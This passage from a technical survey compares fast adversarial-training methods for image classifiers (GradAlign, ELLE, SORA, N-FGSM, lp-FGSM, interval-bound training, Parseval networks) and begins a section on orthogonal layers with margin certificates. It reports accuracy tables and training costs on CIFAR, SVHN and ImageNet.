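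Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, give another reason why alignment helps. For an L2 budget, and a loss that curves upward throughout it, they show that the worst perturbation δ satisfies

δ = ε ∇ₓℓ(x + δ) / ‖∇ₓℓ(x + δ)‖

An attacker can search for it by starting from δ = 0 and repeatedly substituting the latest δ into the right-hand side. The iteration is guaranteed to converge if ε < ‖g‖/(2ν), where ν is the largest curvature within the budget. This bound is a quarter of the distance at which curvature can begin to outweigh the gradient. If the gradient has the same direction before and after the first step, that step is already the solution, and a multi-step attack would gain nothing.

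The drawback is the computation. The penalty contains two input gradients, so training has to differentiate through both with double backpropagation.

### ELLE

ELLE, the method that Abad Rocamora and colleagues proposed in the paper that retrained LLR and CURE, tests linearity without computing any extra gradients. It works as follows:

1. Draw two random points a and b within the budget around the image.
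2. Draw a random number α between 0 and 1, and form the mixture c = (1 − α)a + αb.
3. Compute the loss at all three points.
4. Add λ times the squared error below to the loss on an FGSM example.

error = ℓ(c) − (1 − α)ℓ(a) − αℓ(b)

For a linear loss, the error is zero. In the example above, if a is the clean image, b is the end of the step and α is ½, the loss at the midpoint is 2.1 and the average of the losses at the ends is 0.1. The error is 2, and its square is 4. Computing the three losses takes only forward passes, and an ordinary backward pass then gives the derivative with respect to the weights.

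If the loss is quadratic, the size of the error is ½α(1 − α)|dᵀHd|, where d = b − a. A line between two random points seldom runs along one of the few sharply curved directions of a 3,072-dimensional space, so the error can be small even when the loss curves sharply in the attack direction. This is probably why λ has to be so large. Abad Rocamora and colleagues recommend values from 4,000 to 20,000. Teymourian and colleagues found that on WideResNets, values of λ in this range often caused numerical overflow that ruined the training run.

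### Where the linearity penalties fall behind

The next table gives the accuracies that Teymourian and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 networks under PGD at several test budgets. They trained every network for a budget of 8/255.

| Training | 3/255 | 5/255 | 9/255 | 13/255 | 17/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 71.6% | 61.6% | 42.0% | 23.4% | 10.5% |
| ELLE | 71.4% | 61.9% | 39.7% | 20.1% | 8.0% |
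| N-FGSM | 69.1% | 61.4% | 44.3% | 27.9% | 14.2% |
| PGD-10 | 70.5% | 63.1% | 45.9% | 30.3% | 17.0% |

GradAlign and ELLE both beat ten-step adversarial training (PGD-10) at 3/255, are slightly behind it at 5/255, and trail it by 7 to 10 points at 13/255. As is common with regularizers, they work best for small perturbations, even though these networks also trained on attacked images. Part of their lead at 3/255 comes from higher clean accuracy, which was 82.4% for GradAlign and 83.7% for ELLE, compared with 79.4% for PGD-10. The penalties may also sample the wrong part of the allowed perturbation range, because a random point is on average only about 58% as far from the image, in L2 norm, as the corner that FGSM reaches.

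AutoAttack at 8/255 gives a similar ranking but also shows how often single-step methods fail when the network or dataset changes. Each number below is an average over three runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 42.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GradAlign | 42.5% | 43.6% | 7.7% |
| ELLE | 40.6% | 16.9% | 0.7% |
| N-FGSM | 44.0% | 45.3% | 23.7% |
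| SORA | 43.8% | 45.0% | 23.8% |
| PGD-2 | 42.3% | 42.7% | 22.3% |
| PGD-10 | 46.2% | 47.2% | 25.2% |

On the smaller network, where FGSM-RS didn't collapse, adding GradAlign did not make it more robust. On the WideResNet, GradAlign prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 but usually not on CIFAR-100. N-FGSM, which has no penalty term, produced more robust models than either penalty in all three columns.

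The penalties do even less well on PathMNIST, a set of small medical images. Teymourian and colleagues tried five strengths of GradAlign there, and accuracy under ten-step PGD never exceeded 8.7%. ELLE reached 44.2%, but at a strength of 16,000. On CIFAR-10, the best ELLE strength they tried was 1,000, and raising it to 16,000 lowered accuracy under PGD from 45.1% to 40.7%. Searching for the right strength uses up time the method is meant to save, since two runs of single-step training already need as many passes as one run of PGD-3.

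### Changing the step instead of the loss

SORA, the method by which Teymourian and colleagues estimate where the loss peaks, is meant to keep the step from landing on the far side of the bump. If a step of length α multiplies the slope by r, the estimated distance to the peak is

α / (1 − r)

In the example, the slope goes from 8 to −8, so r is −1 and the formula correctly puts the peak at half the step. If r is 1 or more, the loss is still rising at least as steeply as before, and SORA uses its longest allowed step, 2ε. SORA averages r over many batches, replaces α in the numerator with the constant 0.02, and, for each color value, draws a separate step between zero and the resulting maximum.

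On CIFAR-10, SORA kept the maximum step at its largest value for almost all of training, so its success there must come mostly from the random step lengths. N-FGSM's noise also provides these in its own way, and the two methods score about the same. The estimate matters more on PathMNIST, where removing it cut accuracy under PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%. Under AutoAttack, SORA reached 35.5% there and N-FGSM 1.9%. N-FGSM did better with a WideResNet on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, reaching 16.6% to SORA's 14.3%.

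Mehouachi and Jabari change the shape of the step. They noticed that L-infinity training collapses much more readily than L2 training, and their lp-FGSM takes a step between the two:

δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1), with 1/p + 1/q = 1

As p grows toward infinity, q approaches 1, the last factor approaches 1, and every pixel value moves by ε, as in FGSM. With p = 2, the step follows the gradient, so pixel values with small derivatives hardly move. No single p worked well. With p at 2 or 4, training was stable but accuracy under PGD was only 20% to 40%, and with p at 32 or more, training eventually collapsed.

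The method therefore chooses p for each image from the participation ratio, (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)², which estimates how many pixel values contribute substantially to the gradient. The ratio is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 gradient spread evenly over the image and 1 for a gradient concentrated in one value. In Mehouachi and Jabari's experiments, it dropped sharply as catastrophic overfitting began. When the ratio is low, the FGSM step and the gradient point in very different directions, and lp-FGSM lowers p to bring the two directions closer.

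The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10. Here each network trained for the budget at which it was tested.

| Training | Attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | PGD-50 | 80.9% | 68.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GradAlign | PGD-50 | 81.3% | 69.8% | 50.1% | 35.2% | 26.2% |
| N-FGSM | PGD-50 | 81.4% | 69.1% | 49.5% | 36.8% | 25.1% |
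| lp-FGSM | PGD-50 | 80.8% | 69.6% | 51.3% | 41.1% | 37.2% |
| N-FGSM | AutoAttack | 73.1% | 59.8% | 41.7% | 30.2% | 22.5% |
| lp-FGSM | AutoAttack | 76.1% | 62.1% | 42.4% | 32.1% | 25.9% |

Up to 4/255, all the methods perform about equally well under PGD, so a linearity penalty has little room to help. At larger budgets, GradAlign prevents the collapse in accuracy but does no better than adding noise. At 16/255, lp-FGSM leads N-FGSM by 12 points under PGD but only about 3 under AutoAttack, so most of the PGD lead may be due to PGD being a weaker attack. However, the AutoAttack results come from separate runs with different clean accuracies, and whether a method collapses can also vary between runs. For example, FGSM-RS had 0% accuracy at 8/255 under PGD but 35.8% under AutoAttack, which would be impossible for the same network.

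### Triggers and interval bounds

Nonlinearity in the loss describes catastrophic overfitting but does not fully explain why the network learns such a loss. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor attack, in which someone hides a pattern in the training images so that a network learns to respond to the pattern instead of the picture. In their account, FGSM perturbations come to contain a faint pattern for each class, which reveals the correct label because FGSM uses that label to compute the perturbation.

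To test this, Zhao and colleagues averaged the perturbations for each class during training and added a term that pushed new perturbations away from the average. FGSM-RS then stopped collapsing at 16/255, and its final accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0% to 14.8%. This supports the idea of a shared pattern, but the added term also makes perturbations more varied, which could prevent collapse by itself. The idea is harder to reconcile with their other measurements, which showed that the perturbations of different classes overlapped almost completely in collapsed networks. They have to assume that the telltale pattern makes up only a small part of the perturbations.

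The comparison also suggested two remedies. One epoch of fine-tuning on clean images can restore a collapsed network to stable training, but the collapse reportedly tends to return. A penalty on weights much larger than their layer's average worked better, keeping FGSM-RS stable in all three runs at a budget of 16/255, with 15.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. GradAlign collapsed in all three runs in the same comparison. It had survived at that budget in Mehouachi and Jabari's experiments, so its reliability seems to depend on the network and training schedule.

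*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) borrows a remedy from methods that prove robustness. One such method, interval bound propagation, computes a range that contains each unit's output when every pixel can change by up to ε. If a unit has weights 2 and −3 and each of its inputs can change by up to 0.1, its output can change by at most 0.5. Repeating this for each layer gives a guaranteed upper bound on the loss, though usually a very loose one. For example, if the next unit subtracts one copy of this output from another, the result is always zero, but the method treats the copies as independent and allows a change of up to 1.

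Their training loss, Exp-IBP, multiplies powers of two losses:

(loss under attack)^(1−α) × (interval bound on the loss)^α

Raising α from 0 to 1 moves training gradually from the attack to the bound. De Palma and colleagues had noticed that training with more attack steps also lowers the bound, probably because it makes the network more linear. With α chosen for accuracy under attack, Exp-IBP prevented catastrophic overfitting, and in a few settings it matched or beat five-step PGD training. On CIFAR-10 with large budgets, shallower networks and longer schedules, training on the interval bound alone beat ten-step PGD. Training on such bounds usually reduces clean accuracy, and computing them takes extra time, so De Palma and colleagues also propose ForwAbs, a simpler penalty that prevents catastrophic overfitting with only one additional evaluation of the network.

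### All methods under one protocol

These results are hard to compare because the networks and schedules differ. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with each of more than twenty methods, using no additional data. Mehouachi and Jabari later ran lp-FGSM with the same code. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, with training time relative to plain FGSM.

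| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 1.00 |
| FGSM-RS | 77.7% | 43.1% | 0.95 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 0.97 |
| lp-FGSM | 82.2% | 46.8% | 1.02 |
| ELLE | 77.8% | 32.5% | 1.47 |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% | 1.47 |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 2.81 |
| Multi-step PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 3.48 |
| Multi-step PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 3.52 |

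GradAlign took 80% as long as multi-step PGD with weight averaging and was 2.5 points less robust. N-FGSM came within 0.2 points of GradAlign's robustness in about a third of the time. ELLE's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs, which would fit two runs near 47% and one near 3%. But its average accuracy under 50-step PGD was 47.2%, so at least one of its networks probably had masked gradients, the problem that the linearity penalty was designed to prevent.

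Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, and many of them do surpass plain PGD's 44.3%. But the benchmark applies weight averaging to the single-step methods, so PGD with weight averaging is the fairer baseline, and no single-step method reached its 50.5%. NuAT, which penalizes differences between the network's outputs at nearby points, came closest and took 42% as long. This result may not carry over to other settings, since NuAT averaged only 18.6% with a ResNet-18 and 7.1% with a WideResNet in Teymourian and colleagues' tests.

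### Passes per batch

The input-gradient penalty of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues needs 5 passes per batch by their count. That puts it between single-step training and PGD-3.

| Training | Passes per batch | Relative to single-step training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 0.5 |
| Single-step, including N-FGSM, SORA and lp-FGSM | 4 | 1 |
| Gradient penalty | 5 | 1.25 |
| PGD-2 | 6 | 1.5 |
| PGD-3 | 8 | 2 |
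| LLR with two search steps | about 10 | 2.5 |
| PGD-10 | 22 | 5.5 |

Counting passes predicts that the gradient penalty takes five eighths of PGD-3's time, very close to the 63% measured on Swin-B, but the count is misleading for the linearity penalties. Teymourian and colleagues list 5 passes for both GradAlign and ELLE, leaving out the larger batches and the extra operations that double backpropagation records. In Pan and Yao's measurements, ELLE took as long as about 6 passes of single-step training and GradAlign about 11. ELLE also uses 2.5 GB of memory and GradAlign 2.0 GB, compared with 1.4 GB for FGSM.

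The gradient penalty therefore saves computation only over multi-step adversarial training. On small images, it has no clear advantage over single-step training. With a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the penalty reached 39.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. In tests by Teymourian and colleagues, N-FGSM reached 44.0% on the same architecture, with slightly higher clean accuracy and a fifth fewer passes. The two studies used different activations and training schedules, but a gap of more than four points leaves little reason to prefer the penalty on small images.

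The best argument for the gradient penalty is its reliability on ImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained Swin-B with FGSM at 4/255, and it collapsed: at epoch 57 the network had 52% accuracy under FGSM but only 9.78% under 100-step PGD. The network trained with the gradient penalty did not collapse, and its final accuracy was 54% under the same PGD attack. Swin-B uses a smooth activation, so smoothness alone doesn't prevent catastrophic overfitting. The penalty has no fixed step, so the network can't learn to be robust only at that step's endpoint, and a steep slope at the clean image, like the one in the example, would raise the penalty directly.

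FGSM doesn't always fail on ImageNet. In Mehouachi and Jabari's ResNet-50 comparison, plain FGSM training kept 25.9% accuracy under PGD at 4/255 and collapsed only at 6/255, where lp-FGSM still had 19.8%. Xie and colleagues also trained a robust ResNet-152 at 4/255 with a single-step method. A version with more varied steps, such as N-FGSM or SORA, might therefore succeed on Swin-B where plain FGSM failed, and it would still need one fewer pass per batch than the gradient penalty.

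## Parseval networks

The penalties described so far measure the network's behavior at or near particular images, and most need extra passes through the network. *Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) constrains the weights instead. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, the whole network can't either, so a small change to the pixels causes only a small change in the logits. Training takes the usual two passes per batch plus some arithmetic on the weight matrices, and needs no attack or input gradient.

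### How layers stretch distances

The Lipschitz constant of a layer is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, with distances in the L2 norm, this factor is the largest singular value of W, also called its spectral norm. The singular values are the factors by which W stretches a set of perpendicular directions. Adding a bias shifts all outputs equally, so it doesn't affect distances. ReLU never moves two numbers farther apart, so its constant is 1.

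When each layer feeds the next, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. Twenty layers that each stretch distances by a factor of up to 1.5 could together stretch them by a factor of up to about 3,300. The actual maximum may be smaller, because one layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretches most.

Convolutions need an additional factor because they apply the same weight matrix to overlapping patches of the input. With a 3 × 3 filter, each input value appears in up to nine patches. Copying a vector nine times multiplies its L2 norm by √9 = 3, so the Lipschitz constant of the convolution can be up to three times the spectral norm of its weight matrix.

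A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so the Lipschitz constant of the sum can be up to 1 plus the block's own constant. If the block's constant is 1, the sum's can be up to 2. The WideResNet-28-10 that Cisse and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 has 12 such blocks, so its bound would be 2¹² = 4,096 even if every layer inside the blocks had a constant of 1.

### Three constraints

Parseval training keeps the rows of each weight matrix approximately orthonormal (perpendicular to one another and of length 1), so the singular values are all close to 1. A matrix with orthonormal rows is a Parseval tight frame, which gave the method its name. If the rows had length 1 but were not perpendicular, the matrix could still lengthen some vectors. For example, a matrix with two identical rows, both (1, 0), turns the vector (1, 0) into (1, 1), which is 1.41 times as long.

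For convolutions, the method also divides the output by the square root of the number of copies, which is 3 for a 3 × 3 filter. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved that a convolution's true constant lies between the spectral norm of its weight matrix and that norm times this square root. The division cautiously assumes the upper bound, so the resulting constant is between 1/3 and 1. If it were 1/3 in each of ten successive layers, the signal would shrink by a factor of at least 59,000.

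Parseval networks replace the sum in residual connections with a weighted average, which has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 if both of the averaged functions do. The network learns the two weights, and after each update the training algorithm moves them to the nearest pair of nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. For example, if an update produces 0.7 and 0.5, the algorithm subtracts 0.1 from each.

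### The weight update

Making every weight matrix exactly orthonormal after each training step would take too long. Cisse and colleagues instead follow each ordinary update with one small correction:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

The matrix WWᵀW stretches along the same directions as W, but its singular values are the cubes of those of W. The correction therefore changes each singular value s separately:

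s ← (1 + β)s − βs³

A singular value of 1 does not change, larger values shrink, and smaller positive values grow. Close to 1, each correction multiplies the deviation from 1 by 1 − 2β. With β = 0.0003, the setting for CIFAR-10, one correction changes a singular value of 1.1 to 1.09993. The deviation halves in about 1,150 steps, or roughly three of the 200 epochs at 128 images per batch.

Such a weak pull holds the singular values near 1 only if the training loss doesn't push hard against it. If the ordinary updates add 0.0001 to a singular value at every step, the value settles at about 1.14, where β(s³ − s) = 0.0001. In a chain of 25 layers, constants of 1.14 multiply to about 26, so keeping each layer's constant close to 1 doesn't guarantee that the whole network's constant is close to 1.

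In a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, Cisse and colleagues found that Parseval training kept the weight matrices' singular values tightly concentrated around 1, while ordinary training spread them widely. To save time on large fully connected layers, they corrected only a random 30% of the rows at each step. For convolutions, whose weight matrices are small, they report that the full correction takes negligible time compared with a forward pass.

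The optimizer also affects how well layer constraints work. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compares several constraints over 2,400 training runs, on small fully connected networks for CIFAR-10 and on transformers trained on Shakespeare's text. Muon gave a lower validation loss and a lower Lipschitz bound than AdamW. Cisse and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent, which may not be the best choice for training with layer constraints.

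### What remains unconstrained

The constraints apply only to the hidden layers. The last layer, which produces the logits, has only ordinary weight decay, a mild penalty on large weights. If every hidden layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the whole network's Lipschitz constant is at most the last layer's spectral norm, which can be greater than 1.

Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that robustness depends on the Lipschitz constant relative to the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit, not on the constant alone. Rescaling the logits changes the constant without changing any prediction, as with the linear classifier discussed earlier.

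Batch normalization causes a more serious problem. It divides each channel of a layer's output by that channel's standard deviation and multiplies the result by a learned factor. Suppose it directly follows a convolution whose outputs have a standard deviation of 0.9. Dividing the convolution's output by 3 reduces the standard deviation to 0.3, but batch normalization then divides by 0.3 instead of 0.9, so the final output is the same as before. The learned factor can also stretch the output further.

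Cisse and colleagues leave batch normalization out of their analysis and mention it only in the training recipe for the ordinary networks. Tsuzuku and colleagues say that the Parseval networks used it too, and that it cancels the constraint on the weights. If so, the networks in the published experiments had no useful bound on their Lipschitz constants. Parseval training could still help by making the singular values more equal. Cisse and colleagues suggest this is why their networks trained faster than ordinary ones.

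### What the bound guarantees at 8/255

Even a network with a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 would have only a weak guarantee at the usual budget. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the vector that has a 1 for the correct class. This difference is longest when the network puts all its probability on one wrong class. It then has one entry of 1 and one of −1, and its length is √2. If Λ is the network's Lipschitz constant, a perturbation δ can therefore raise the loss by at most

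√2 · Λ · ‖δ‖

On CIFAR-10, an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 1.74. With Λ = 1, the loss could rise by up to 2.46, but a rise of 0.69 can flip a two-class decision even if the loss starts at zero. To keep the possible rise below 0.69, the L2 norm must be below 0.49, which corresponds to an L-infinity budget of about 2.3/255.

The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that the loss rises at its steepest possible rate throughout the perturbation. On an image the network classifies correctly and confidently, the loss is nearly flat at first. Tsuzuku and colleagues avoid this assumption by using the logits directly. They prove that a perturbation can't change the prediction if the correct logit's lead is at least √2 · Λ · ‖δ‖. At 8/255 with Λ = 1, a lead of 2.46 is enough, which with two classes corresponds to a loss of only 0.08. Such proofs require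 constraints that hold exactly, which Parseval training doesn't provide.

The theory and the experiments also use different norms. Cisse and colleagues tried only the L2 constraint but tested it with an L-infinity attack. They describe an L-infinity version of the bound, which would limit the sum of the absolute weights in each row of a weight matrix, but did not try it.

### From signal-to-noise ratios to budgets

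Cisse and colleagues report the size of an attack as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the L2 norm of the image x with that of the perturbation δ:

SNR = 20 log₁₀(‖x‖ / ‖δ‖)

A higher ratio means a smaller perturbation, and an increase of 20 makes the perturbation ten times smaller. FGSM changes every value by ε, so the number of values cancels out of the fraction, leaving

ε = r · 10^(−SNR/20)

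where r is the root-mean-square pixel value of the image. With pixel values between 0 and 1, r is about 0.53 for a typical CIFAR-10 image. A ratio of 33 then corresponds to about 3/255.

The conversion depends on the pixel scale. Cisse and colleagues subtract the mean from each color channel and divide by the standard deviation, which is about a quarter of the pixel range. If they computed the ratio after this step, each budget would be less than half as large, and a ratio of 33 would mean about 1.4/255. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020), a thesis on a later regularizer, supports the larger estimate by equating a ratio of about 33 with an L-infinity budget of 0.01, or 2.6/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

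The next table gives the CIFAR-10 results for the WideResNet, with approximate budgets for pixel values between 0 and 1.

| SNR | Budget | Ordinary | Parseval | FGSM training | Parseval with FGSM training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 95.63% | 96.28% | 95.49% | 96.08% |
| 50 | 0.4/255 | 90.16% | 93.03% | 91.17% | 92.51% |
| 45 | 0.8/255 | 85.97% | 90.40% | 88.90% | 90.05% |
| 40 | 1.4/255 | 76.62% | 81.76% | 86.75% | 86.89% |
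| 33 | 3/255 | 67.21% | 69.10% | 84.87% | 84.53% |

On CIFAR-10, the Parseval network is more accurate than the FGSM-trained one by 1.9 points at 0.4/255 and 1.5 points at 0.8/255, but it is 5 points behind at 1.4/255 and 16 points behind at 3/255. On CIFAR-100, it leads by 5.4 points at the smallest budget and trails by 10.6 at the largest. These results fit the usual claim that Parseval networks do better against small perturbations, but "small" here means less than one step of an 8-bit pixel value. The standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of about 24.6 dB. The paper includes sample images at 24.7 dB, but its table of accuracies stops at 33 dB.

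At the largest of these budgets, the weighted averages in the residual connections matter more than the orthonormal rows. With orthonormal rows alone, accuracy at 3/255 was 61.38%, almost six points below the ordinary network. On SVHN, the full method improved accuracy under attack by about one point or less at every budget. Its clean accuracy was 98.13%, below the ordinary network's 98.38%, although the paper describes Parseval networks as more accurate on clean images from every dataset.

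Cisse and colleagues also recommend combining Parseval training with FGSM training for larger perturbations, but their results offer little support for this. At 3/255, the combination is slightly less accurate than FGSM training alone on CIFAR-10 and much less accurate on CIFAR-100 (39.56% compared with 51.78%).

### A single-step attack and a single-step baseline

These experiments used only FGSM attacks, so all the accuracies are probably far too high. The ordinary network kept 67% accuracy at about 3/255, but multi-step attacks reduce the accuracy of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks to almost nothing at similar budgets, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found at 4/255.

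The adversarial training baseline was also single-step. It replaced half of each batch with FGSM examples and drew a new perturbation size for each batch from a truncated normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. The paper doesn't give the unit, but it is presumably one pixel level out of 255. If so, most of the training perturbations were smaller than the largest test perturbation.

The baseline's accuracy falls by only 1.9 points between 1.4/255 and 3/255, which could reflect real robustness or catastrophic overfitting. The varying perturbation size makes overfitting less likely, but it can't be ruled out without a multi-step attack. The experiments therefore can't establish how Parseval training compares with adversarial training, even at the budgets where it appears to do better.

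### Tests by other researchers

Three groups later retrained Parseval networks and tested them with stronger attacks. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained theirs on SVHN with the same WideResNet design and β as Cisse and colleagues. They then used Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, optimizing the perturbation over 100 steps.

Yan, Guo and Zhang (2018) applied Parseval training to normally trained networks in *Deep Defense*, which is unrelated to the similarly named method of Lin and colleagues. They compared the results with a weak form of adversarial training, which adds a fixed set of DeepFool examples to the training data instead of attacking the current network at every step.

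The third group (Lassance, Gripon and Ortega, *Laplacian Networks*, 2018) trained an 18-layer PreActResNet on CIFAR-10 with a much stronger correction. Their β of 0.01 halves deviations in about 35 steps, and they applied the correction to all rows. They fixed both weights in the residual connections at ½ instead of learning them. The 2020 thesis adds PGD results for this setup.

| Dataset and network | Attack and budget | Ordinary | Parseval | Fixed DeepFool examples |
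|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | PGD-20, 2.6/255 | 1.18% | 1.72% | |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | PGD, 2.6/255 | 21.34% | 27.91% | 27.08% |
| CIFAR-10, network-in-network | PGD, 2.6/255 | 34.41% | 36.59% | 45.51% |
| MNIST, fully connected | PGD, 0.1 | 1.19% | 1.18% | 4.11% |
| MNIST, LeNet | PGD, 0.1 | 26.17% | 23.06% | 50.67% |
| SVHN, WideResNet-16-4 | Carlini–Wagner, L2 0.2 | 72.38% | 71.35% | |
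| SVHN, WideResNet-16-4 | Carlini–Wagner, L2 0.5 | 20.98% | 17.92% | |
| SVHN, WideResNet-16-4 | Carlini–Wagner, L2 1.0 | 2.02% | 0.94% | |

Parseval training's best result was a gain of 6.6 points on the small convolutional network. It made little difference in most of the other tests, and on SVHN it was slightly worse than ordinary training at all three perturbation budgets. The smallest of these, spread evenly over the image, would change each value by only about 0.9/255, so the method didn't help there even in the range where it had done best against FGSM.

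The first row gives the clearest comparison with the original experiment. At a signal-to-noise ratio of about 33, Cisse and colleagues' Parseval network had 69.10% accuracy under FGSM, while the one in the thesis had 1.72% under 20-step PGD. The two networks differ in size and training, but ordinary networks showed a similar gap, with 67.21% in the original experiment and 1.18% in the thesis. Most of the difference therefore comes from the attack or the setup, not from a bad implementation of Parseval training.

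In another experiment in the thesis, a network adversarially trained on seven-step PGD at 8/255 had 32.78% accuracy under 20-step PGD at the same budget. The Parseval network did far worse against a perturbation about a third as large. But the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy was only 76.39%, while the Parseval network's was close to 90%.

Yan and colleagues' PGD figures probably overstate every method's robustness, since their ordinary networks withstood the attack far more often than the one in the thesis at the same stated budget. Their FGSM tests used three perturbation sizes for each network and showed a pattern like the one in the original paper. On the small convolutional network, Parseval training raised accuracy from 61.62% to 69.19% at the smallest size and from 37.84% to 50.43% at the middle one, but lowered it from 23.85% to 22.13% at the largest. On the network-in-network,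 it lowered accuracy at the largest size from 33.56% to 17.74%.

Some measurements are more favorable. The thesis's DeepFool figures imply that fooling the Parseval network took perturbations about a third larger than fooling the ordinary network. This improvement is far smaller than the one Finlay and Oberman measured for PGD training. Parseval training also reduced the clean error on CIFAR-10 from 11.9% to 10.3%, which agrees with Cisse and colleagues' finding that it is a useful regularizer for unattacked images. This benefit depended on β. On a 32 × 32 version of ImageNet, where the thesis reports difficulty tuning β, clean accuracy fell from 52.1% to 48.1%.

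### Why separate limits on each layer help so little

Batch normalization explains part of the failure. Tsuzuku and colleagues' own method, Lipschitz-margin training, includes the normalization layers when it computes the network's Lipschitz bound L. During training, it adds √2 · c · L to every wrong class's logit, where c is the L2 distance to protect, so the network has to give the correct class a lead so large that no perturbation of that size can erase it. On the SVHN network, this raised accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack at a distance of 0.5 to 55.11%, compared with 17.92% for Parseval training, and reduced clean accuracy to 96.38%. The method differs from Parseval training in how it handles batch normalization and in requiring a larger lead, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

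A second reason is that the product of layer constants can be far larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. The product of their constants is 4, but together they leave every distance unchanged. For a small network trained normally, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that the best bound they could compute was about 40 times too large. Lowering such a bound restricts many layers that weren't making the network vulnerable.

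A single Lipschitz constant also applies in regions that contain no images, which is a weakness of Finlay and Oberman's simpler bound too. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, describe an ideal robust classifier as nearly constant around the images of each class, with sharp transitions in the empty space between classes. A global limit would penalize this classifier for transitions that no small perturbation of a real image could reach.

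The thesis found the reverse problem in a Parseval network by using random perturbations to estimate the steepest slope within various distances of 1,000 training images. The Parseval network was less steep than the ordinary one over long distances, but its slope rose quickly close to the images, where an attacker limited to small perturbations operates.

Orthonormal rows may also preserve too much information. In the fourth layer of Cisse and colleagues' fully connected CIFAR-10 network, 99% of the variation among images took up 56% of the available dimensions with Parseval training, but only 0.5% with ordinary training and 0.4% with FGSM training. Cisse and colleagues see this as a better use of the network's capacity. Tsuzuku and colleagues object that a layer with all its singular values near 1 can't discard features irrelevant to the class, which an attacker may be able to exploit. Neither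 paper tests this explanation directly, but FGSM training evidently works without the extra dimensions.

Roth and colleagues compared global and local limits on CIFAR-10. Their global penalty, which other researchers had proposed, reduces the largest singular value of each weight matrix but, unlike Parseval training, leaves the smaller ones alone. Their local penalty reduces the largest singular value of the whole network's Jacobian at each training image. They set each penalty's strength so that clean accuracy matched that of an adversarially trained network, then attacked all the networks with ten gradient steps.

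The global penalty gave hardly any protection and left the Jacobian's singular values at test images almost unchanged. The local penalty made both a seven-layer network and a WideResNet-28-10 as robust as adversarial training did. Roth and colleagues also proved that the local penalty and adversarial training are equivalent if the perturbations stay within one linear region of a ReLU network, the attack takes very large steps before each projection, and its loss is the distance between the clean and attacked logits.

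The proof works because the local penalty and PGD training both find the most sensitive direction by repeatedly passing a vector forward and backward through the network. The local penalty therefore takes as much computation as the PGD training it matches. The global penalty takes far less because it depends only on the weights, but this also means it doesn't reflect how the network behaves at the images an attacker will change.

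## Orthogonal layers that certify robustness

Parseval training only pushes the weight matrices toward orthogonality, so the network's Lipschitz constant stays unknown and only attacks can test the network's robustness. Later researchers made the constraint exact. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, the gap between the network's two highest logits gives a radius within which provably no perturbation can change the prediction. Computing this radius takes a single forward pass.

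### The margin certificate

A network is 1-Lipschitz if its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, here in the L2 norm. Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation δ to an image and the vector of logits changes by Δ. Then

‖Δ‖ ≤ ‖δ‖

Let a be the predicted class and b any other class. For a given length of Δ, the lead of a over b shrinks most if a's logit falls by some amount t and b's logit rises by t. This change has length √(t² + t²) = √2 · t and reduces the lead by 2t, which is √2 times its length. Therefore

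new lead ≥ old lead − √2 · ‖δ‖

and the prediction can't change as long as

‖δ‖ < (highest logit − second-highest logit) / √2

Checking the second-highest logit is enough because the remaining classes are further behind. For a network with Lipschitz constant L, the radius is divided by L, as in the condition Tsuzuku and colleagues proved.

For example, if the logits are 2.0, 1.7 and 0.4, the lead is 0.3 and the proven radius is 0.3/√2, or 0.212. A perturbation of that length could at most make the top two logits equal, at 1.85. The usual test radius is 36/255, or about 0.141, which requires a lead of 0.2, so this image passes. An image with a lead of 0.15 has a proven radius of 0.106 and fails, even if no adversarial example exists within 0.141.

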